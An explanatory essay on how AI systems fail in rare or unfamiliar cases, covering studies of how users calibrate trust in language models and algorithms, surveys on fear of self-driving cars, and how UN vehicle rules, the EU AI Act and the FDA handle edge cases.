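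A verifier can prove that a sign reader gives the right answer for one photograph of a quay sign and for every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than 2 per cent. The proof doesn't cover a second photograph of the same sign taken from another angle or in snow, because its pixels differ by far more than that. Nobody can define the set of all photographs of a quay sign as precisely.

Proofs are more practical for the parts of a car that work with a short list of facts. Engineers could prove that the planning software never commands the car to move forward while its record shows a school bus with active signals. But if an entry in that record is wrong, as the remote assistant's answer in Austin was, software that satisfies the proof could still drive the car past the children.

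## How do users judge systems that fail in unfamiliar cases?

Tests and proofs don't cover every unfamiliar case, so users have to judge for themselves when to rely on a system. Their trust is justified if it follows the system's reliability on the task at hand. Let r(x) be the probability that the system handles case x correctly, b(x) the user's estimate of that probability, and τ the lowest probability at which relying on the system makes sense. A user relies on the system too much when r(x) < τ < b(x), and too little when b(x) < τ < r(x).

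Users need to know more than a system's average accuracy to decide which outputs to check. Suppose a model summarises 99 per cent of ordinary discharge letters correctly but only 60 per cent of unusual ones, which make up 3 per cent of the total. Its overall accuracy is about 98 per cent. A doctor who expects 98 per cent accuracy on every letter is right on average. But if she checks only the summaries she thinks are less than 95 per cent likely to be right, she will check none and miss the errors in two in five summaries of unusual letters.

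### Guessing from one answer to the next

Users rarely know r(x), so they infer it from what they have seen the system do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences with participants from Prolific, a paid-survey website. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

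For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them fairly well. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their views more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some of people's natural inferences were mistaken. For example, people who saw the model Llama-2 correctly track the positions of players in a football puzzle became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

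A better model can give worse results in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model may sensibly use it only for arithmetic.

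The researchers scored eight models on how well their answers matched what users were predicted to expect. A correct answer earned b, the user's predicted belief that it would be correct, and a wrong answer earned α(1 − b). The researchers divided each model's total by the highest score possible for that model. A large α represents a user for whom misplaced trust would do serious harm. The user should rely on the model only when b is above a threshold of α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50 per cent, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With a threshold of 99 per cent, it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers concluded that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes would do serious harm.

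The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and was calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using beliefs that BERT predicted. Dividing by each model's highest possible score also removes the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the answers a model gets wrong. People would therefore doubt GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less than Alpaca's, but GPT-4 would give them far fewer wrong answers. All eight models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

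Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make many of these misjudgements because they assume that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. In their study, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of 414 school mathematics problems, while the average person solved 67 per cent. How hard a problem was for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's performance.

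Users also carry beliefs about a system from one kind of task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. The researchers regard starting afresh with each task as the rational policy. That seems too strict, since performance on one task is some evidence of a system's general quality, but it is poor evidence of a particular weakness.

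Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user expects 80 per cent accuracy, as firmly as if she had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. She then sees ten more answers, only four of them right. Under Bayes' rule she would lower her estimate to (8 + 4)/20 = 60 per cent, but at half the rate she would lower it only to 70. A system that fails only on rare inputs would not give her this many failures to learn from.

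### Consultants who trusted GPT-4 too far

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured how misplaced reliance on AI can harm professionals' work. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023 and involved 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, with GPT-4 as the AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better answers.

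Other consultants received a business case that the researchers had designed to be difficult for GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes included details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
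| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The graders who scored coherence did not know which recommendation was correct. They gave higher marks to consultants who had used GPT-4 even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading a wrong recommendation would have had less reason to doubt it. The lesson in prompting may have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

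The researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would fail, so the result doesn't show how often consultants face tasks like it. A current model might well solve it, but newer models also have weak points that users have to find. Later research has tested people's expectations with other tasks rather than repeating this case. For example, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 24 tasks in easy and difficult versions and concludes that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple ones.

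### What people do after seeing an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people relied too little on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

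In each of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

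Later work shows that this is far from universal. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. On average, people preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a smaller average aversion of 0.21. It argued that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers measure it.

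Aversion hasn't disappeared, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from a decision aid about 45 per cent of the time, and this mistake was more common than accepting wrong advice.

When a person and an AI work together, the person may get the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants trusted a technician less after the technician failed, while their trust in the AI showed no significant change. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed from each other, so this only hints that people can lose more trust in the person than in the AI. In cases like the remote assistant in Austin, blaming the employee could leave people trusting the whole system more than they should.

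### Do strange errors cost more trust?

If people expect AI to have human strengths and weaknesses, an error that no person would make should shock them more than one a person might make. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot for parents that sometimes misunderstands a question. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, such a chatbot might explain where to install one, which is useless, or recommend a brand of baby food, which is also useless but much stranger.

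The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which Dewey's answers were equally useless but one was stranger than the other, and showed one kind or the other to 905 current or expecting parents. Trust fell 75 per cent further after the strange errors. When participants were offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Few people in either group went on to use Dewey, about 6 and 15 respectively.

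Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find one. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

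Bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. This 6-cent drop is much smaller than the tool's record would justify, since a 90 per cent chance of winning 50 cents, after one error, is worth 45 cents, and a 50 per cent chance, after five, is worth 25. The small drop resembles the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues observed. Participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about doing so may explain the low bids after a single error.

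Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if they can see a pattern in them. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so they could fairly easily notice that the tool failed on simple ones. Dewey's users had no such pattern to go by. This difference could plausibly reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested it directly. The diagram experiment also could not have reliably detected an effect of a cent or two.

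Dreyfuss and Raux treat the extra loss of trust as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. A parent who gave up on Dewey probably did lose something. Still, a strange error can be a useful warning that the system's weak points differ from a person's. The sensible response is to keep using the system but check its answers, even to easy questions.

### Trust in self-driving cars

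The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys US drivers about riding in self-driving vehicles. In January 2025 it interviewed more than 1,000 drivers (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Of these, 13 per cent said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, 61 per cent were afraid and 26 per cent were unsure (KQAK, *AAA*).

| AAA survey | Share of drivers afraid |
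|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The best evidence that publicised incidents affect opinion is the rise in fear of self-driving cars in 2018. Fear had been easing, as Korosec (2018) reported in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*. It then rose ten points after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal, according to Hawkins in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. With about a thousand people in each survey, chance would rarely produce a change of more than four points. The timing suggests that the crashes caused the increase, though a survey can't rule out other causes.

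According to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, fear rose even more between 2022 and 2023, by 13 points. No single event clearly accounts for the rise. Fear then fell slightly by early 2024, even though the Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco the previous October. National opinion therefore doesn't follow individual accidents closely. The January 2025 survey came before Waymo's school-bus incidents, so it can't show whether they had any effect.

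These surveys measure fear of self-driving vehicles in general, not in a particular company, city or type of weather, so they can't show whether people's trust is justified. Fear of driverless cars can also coexist with too much trust in cars that still need a driver. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision, which those systems could not do. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) also lists drivers' overreliance as a known problem of partial automation.

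### Which remedies improve decisions?

Users who are told where a system fails still have to match each new case to the description. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), people learned a language model's failure patterns and then tried to predict its failures. The lessons helped with some subjects, such as global facts, and misled people on others. Participants expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios before the lessons but on only 3 afterwards, probably because the questions resembled a type they had learned it handles well. A doctor warned that a system "may be unreliable on unusual letters" would similarly have to decide which letters are unusual.

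Expressing uncertainty can help users because it applies to the specific answer they are reading. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. These phrases only help if the system uses them when its answers are likely to be wrong, and models that often guess when they don't know an answer may not do so.

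People sometimes discount a system's confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly overruled an AI's confident accusations. Those who thought they could outperform the AI tended to depart further from its scores. Displaying a system's confidence may therefore have little effect on users who are sure they know better.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people judge AI advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging reviews and on law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the combined decisions more accurate. In *Guided By AI* (2024), a study of AI suggestions for exploring data, 71 per cent of participants said they trusted the suggestions. Trust was high however much the system revealed about how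 it worked, and had no measurable relation to the system's accuracy. In an edge case, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may be worse than no explanation.

Other remedies aim to make people use algorithms more. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that such measures modestly reduce aversion overall (effect size 0.23). Greater use improves decisions when the algorithm is more accurate than the person, as in Dietvorst's studies, but would worsen them on a task like the consultants' business case.

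Dreyfuss and Raux improved decisions by making the AI seem less human. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to a person or an AI and saw whether the attempt succeeded. People were better at the easy problems (78 per cent against 66), and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66 per cent against 23). One group saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, while the other saw a "black box". At the end, 73 per cent of the black-box group chose the best policy, using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw the named AI.

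The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people. The participants also had help that users seldom get. A green or blue label showed each problem's type, and they saw the result of each choice straight away. A doctor reading a summary of an unusual letter has no such label and may not learn for weeks that the summary was wrong.

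## What do regulators require for rare and unfamiliar situations?

Users are poor judges of where a system will fail, so in transport and medicine the law does not leave that judgement entirely to them. Approving every product that passes a published set of tests works for seat belts, because a belt that holds in one standard crash will probably hold in similar ones. This approach is less reliable for a system that learns from data, because the manufacturer can train it on the published tests, and a pass is then weak evidence of how it handles anything else.

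UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020 and covers automated lane-keeping, contains a typical fixed test. Suppose a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and is slower by v metres per second. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of v²/(2 · 6) metres to lose the difference in speed. At a closing speed of v, that gap lasts v/(2 · 6) seconds. The regulation allows 0.35 seconds more for the car to react, and requires it to avoid a collision if

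time to collision > v/(2 · 6) + 0.35

For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. An inspector can check this on a track, and another would reach the same verdict. But the formula covers only one manoeuvre, and nobody could write a formula for every situation a car may encounter. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), which compares weapon systems with cars, argues that the open world of traffic makes requirements and testing "necessarily incomplete". Engineers can reduce the remaining risk but not eliminate it.

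### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving, which have largely the same technical content. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Each government decides how to write that regulation into its national law.

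Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast entry into force within about a month. The global regulation binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that China's own mandatory standard, published on 30 July, will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It also reports that Chinese officials had told the UN's experts that their national rules follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

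The UN rules contain few formulas like the one for lane-keeping. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

**Critical situations.** The rules divide driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft from early 2026, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must detect and respond to anything relevant to the driving task, and must aim to make any collision it can't avoid less severe. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

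That benchmark suits edge cases quite well. A careful driver who has never seen a quay sign would probably slow down, so a regulator can expect the same of a car without having listed the sign. But it is hard to prove that a car meets the benchmark. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. There is hardly any data on what careful drivers do in rare situations, so the manufacturer and the authority could reasonably disagree and have no way to settle the matter.

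Regulators also have to decide what counts as relevant. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an advocacy organisation, proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the group put the question off until a later meeting.

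Manufacturers must describe the system's operational design domain, including the places, road types, weather, lighting and traffic it covers. The system must respond safely when it reaches the limits of that domain. If it relies on a person to take over and that person doesn't respond, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition". Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, this is normally a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the hard shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

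Stopping in a lane can be dangerous, as the complaints from emergency crews show. SAE International, an engineering body, proposed clarifying that every system must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving its domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But SAE also pointed out, in a second paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE reads this requirement as not covering a car that reached one by stopping somewhere unsafe.

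These provisions do little to address unfamiliar inputs inside the domain. If the maker has specified European roads in daylight, a quay sign at noon is within the domain even if the training data contained only a few pictures of it. Because the car is still inside the domain, there is no boundary for it to detect and nothing to trigger a stop.

Manufacturers must combine simulation with track and road tests. They must show that their simulators are credible and that they understand the simulators' limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Credibility is hardest to show for events that manufacturers can only simulate, such as a tornado.

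A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that the evidence is sufficient. The overall claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its domain. A supporting claim might be that the car waits at a stopped school bus until its signals turn off. The evidence could be 50,000 simulated encounters, some track trials and recordings from the road. The developer would have to argue that the simulated buses resemble real ones and that results from an earlier software release still apply to the current one.

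For situations nobody has listed, the manufacturer needs a different kind of claim, such as that its search was thorough enough to leave little risk undiscovered. The evidence could include how often the test fleet still encounters new kinds of object, a measure similar to Good and Turing's estimate. The draft sets no maximum for this rate. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the vehicle's life.

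After release, manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on other significant ones, and report periodically on broader trends. They must also use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. This is the main way unlisted cases are added, but it works only after someone has encountered them.

Warning signs that come before a crash would help. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission has tested some on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. These are good results, but measures of closeness still miss violations like those at school buses.

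### What the drafters still have to settle

Countries began discussing fixes to the rules within months of adopting them. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. An edge-case requirement with no assessment provisions would still be binding, but authorities might have no agreed way to check compliance.

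Another British paper suggests possible rules for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. This gap is known from the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars waited for remote confirmation that came late. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators find it hard to trace the cause of an accident in such a system, so it would also be hard for a manufacturer to argue that a repair has dealt with it.

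The forum is also preparing a guidance document, with explanations and examples but no new obligations. It could go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could be in force by then, so the first authorities to receive an application may have to interpret the regulation without the agreed guidance. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

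### The European Union's road experiment

The European Union already had similar rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also combines an audit of safety management with traffic scenarios, checks on simulators and reports from use. Its list of scenarios to consider gives authorities a more specific starting point than the UN rules do. As first published, it also suggested a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, but allowed manufacturers to justify other measures.

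By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate that it meets that target. A thousand vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take almost seven years to reach that total. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on driving alone to make its case before approval, and has to argue from simulations, near-misses and the design.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises the result of three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles. Design domains limit where automated systems may drive, scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of how its parts work, and road testing and monitoring after sale remove the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it. He argues that these changes create a real-world experiment with the public as its subjects, because approval never resolves the uncertainty and authorities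 and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after it.

Eriksson's description is largely right, but the alternative is less clear. No test before release could resolve the uncertainty about rare deaths, so refusing approval until one did would amount to a ban. Human drivers also impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Still, if approval begins an experiment, it makes sense to demand some of the usual protections, such as a small start, published results and, as in drug trials, a rule for when to stop. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school runs, there was no agreed number of incidents at which the company had to comply.

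In feedback on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, objects that an audit is not enough to verify that a car follows another country's traffic laws. It wants tests on that country's roads, including a check that the car recognises the border and adapts. Crossing a border can produce a concept shift, in which the same junction calls for a different action. An auditor who reads only the manufacturer's procedures could easily miss that a car still follows the first country's rules.

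### What the United States requires

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves them before sale. Federal safety standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), so state governments do most of the day-to-day oversight. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls once the cars are on the road.

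This may change. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, such requirements must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and the test procedures must let manufacturers confirm that their vehicles comply. The United States voted for the UN's global regulation, but a requirement that a safety case be convincing would hardly meet this legal standard. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules.

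American law therefore pushes NHTSA towards fixed tests, and the agency plans to have tests of behavioural competencies by 2028. A behavioural competency is something a driver must be able to do, such as giving way to an ambulance or stopping for a school bus. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on competencies, safety cases, emergency crews, roadworks and remote assistance. The public can comment until at least July 2027.

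A school-bus test would be easy to write, but Waymo's cars might well have passed one in July 2025 and failed it in September, after the company changed its software. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* warns that periodic certification cannot track such updates. Manufacturers would need to repeat the test with every release, which is much cheaper in a simulator than on a track.

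NHTSA can already be more flexible with vehicles that don't comply with existing standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. Since June 2025 it has been willing to exempt them on terms that it can change as the system develops. A company might start at low speed in one district and get permission for a larger area later. Starting small would also limit the number of people exposed to an undiscovered fault.

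NHTSA's crash-reporting order yields useful information, but most of the events it captures are not the ones needed to assess how systems handle unfamiliar situations. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The order covers crashes, so it did not capture the school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta, which involved none. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report miles driven, whether the car was outside its design domain and whether it used remote assistance. Mileage would provide the denominator that comparisons between fleets usually lack.

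In Texas, where cities cannot make their own rules for driverless cars, new state rules took effect in 2026. A company now needs authorisation from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate commercially without a driver. It must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe state if the system fails, and it must provide a plan for emergency crews. The department can restrict or suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The state can therefore stop a fleet quickly, but before release it relies on the company's own assurance that the vehicles can handle edge cases.

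### ISO/PAS 8800 and synthetic edge cases

Regulators often leave it to technical standards to detail what counts as good evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the older standard for faults and breakdowns.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that the older standard, ISO 26262, is not enough for AI components. Under that standard, engineers can rate a component "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management suffices, but an AI component with that rating can still misread a scene and create a hazard. The paper therefore argues for analysing such components under ISO 21448 as well, and applies ISO/PAS 8800 to camera-based driver assistance.

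The main addition for edge cases is that engineers have to treat a dataset much like a part of the car. They set requirements for it, design it, check it, analyse how its shortcomings could cause harm, and maintain it. If a team generates 5,000 pictures of quay signs in snow because it has almost no real ones, it would need to state which gap the pictures are meant to fill, check that they show what they should, and look for differences between generated and real snow that could cause the model to make errors.

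If the same generator produced both the training and the test pictures, the model could get a perfect score by learning some quirk of the generator. If the model reads 98 per cent of new generated pictures correctly but only 35 of 50 real photographs, the generated pictures may still be useful for training, but the team can't count them as evidence that the car copes with snow. Even a small set of real photographs is therefore valuable for testing, provided it is kept out of training. Where no real recordings of an event exist, the standard can require the team to document the weakness, but the weakness remains.

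### The EU AI Act

Outside vehicles, the broadest rules are in the EU's AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. The duties will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. They mostly don't apply directly to cars, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes vehicle rules.

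Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of software that ranks emergency calls by urgency must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and judge the residual risk acceptable. A caller who whispers because there is a burglar in the house is surely a foreseeable case. For cases that nobody could have foreseen, the Act relies on the provider learning about them later.

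Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The provider must also identify gaps in the data and consider the place and setting of use. Representative data can miss edge cases, because a random sample may contain no whispering callers. A provider that wants the system to handle such calls has to collect more of them than a representative sample would contain. The word "sufficiently" allows this, but a provider could also argue that its random sample is enough.

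Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A warning that the software is less reliable with quiet speech would be useful to a dispatcher, although the experiments on teaching people a model's errors suggest that many would misapply it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, for example through a backup. The backup here could be to send every call with poor sound straight to a person.

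Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after sale and use the results in the risk management required by Article 9. If software that ranks emergency calls treats a whispered call as trivial and somebody gets hurt, the provider should hear of it and add the case to its tests. This depends on the emergency service noticing that the ranking was wrong.

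For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance. Independent assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products regulated by other laws that require it. A general-purpose language model is high-risk in this sense only when somebody builds it into a system for one of the listed uses, though providers of the most capable models have separate duties concerning large-scale risks.

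Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something engineers can check. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was a major reason for postponing the duties, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Without the standards, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means for its own data.

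### Medical devices and missing patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale. It can't list every unusual patient, so it looks at which patients and hospitals the maker's data leaves out. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommends that makers describe how their data reflects the intended patients, for instance in age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and state which clinical sites and equipment the data came from. The test data should be independent of the training data, preferably from different sites. Makers should report results for relevant groups as well as the average, and describe known limitations in the labelling.

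Testing at new sites is a good way of catching shortcuts like the hospital's metal token on chest X-rays. A similar check would probably have exposed the poor performance of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan before other hospitals adopted it. (The FDA's review applies only to software that counts as a medical device, which much hospital software does not.)

Accuracy measured on a small group is uncertain. If a test of 2,000 patients includes 20 with a rare condition and the model is right about 18 of them, its measured accuracy for that group is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99. To narrow that interval, the maker has to deliberately recruit more patients with the condition. This may be impossible for a disease that affects a few hundred people in the country, and an honest maker would then state on the label that nobody knows how well the model works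 for these patients.

The FDA has gone further than the other regulators on updates. In final guidance from December 2024, it explains how a maker can get planned changes approved in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that grades eye disease might plan to support a new type of camera. It could commit to collecting 1,000 images from that camera, retraining the model, and releasing it only if accuracy reaches a stated level on the new images without falling on the old ones. If the update meets those conditions, the maker does not need to submit a new application.

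Retesting on old cases might also have revealed the side effects of Waymo's August 2025 release, if those cases included a school bus. Advance approval works less well for an edge case nobody foresaw, because the maker has to describe the planned change beforehand. But it can describe a general procedure, such as adding images from poorly served groups and retesting on all of them.

Monitoring is the least settled part. The 2025 draft recommends that makers plan how to track performance in use, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure it. Makers must already report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but if a model misses a rare disease, the doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software.

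### Who must show what about cases nobody has listed?

| | UN vehicle rules | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | FDA, medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Manufacturer argues that the remaining risk is not unreasonable | Provider covers foreseeable risks and makes the system as resilient as possible | Maker shows results at other sites and for different patient groups |
| Who checks | An approval authority, or whoever national law names | Mostly the provider itself | FDA reviewers, for devices that need review |
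| After release | Reports of critical and significant occurrences | Monitoring by the provider, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of deaths and serious injuries, and updates under an approved plan |

In every column, the maker produces the evidence. Only the UN rules require it to make a single argument about all the risk that remains, including risk from situations it hasn't identified. The FDA's approach is narrower but easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether the test data came from a new hospital. Under the AI Act, the provider's own staff usually decide what was foreseeable, and an outsider may look at their reasoning only after something has gone wrong.

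### Safety cases or fixed tests?

The main argument for safety cases is that they can change as fast as the system and the known hazards do. Sidley says the global regulation took roughly ten years to finalise. If it had consisted of fixed tests, adding one for a newly discovered danger could also have taken years, whereas a manufacturer can add a hazard to its safety case the same week. Fixed tests also work poorly across systems that work in different ways, since a weakness of one may not exist in another. New kinds of AI system may have no validated standard to test against, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes about end-to-end driving.

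But the manufacturer chooses the claims, runs the simulator and selects the results. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A reviewer can find a bad argument in a document fairly easily, but an omitted hazard is harder to notice because the document doesn't mention it. If Waymo had written in July 2025 that its cars wait for school buses, the evidence might have been sound, but the claim would have become false a few weeks later when a team changed another part of the software.

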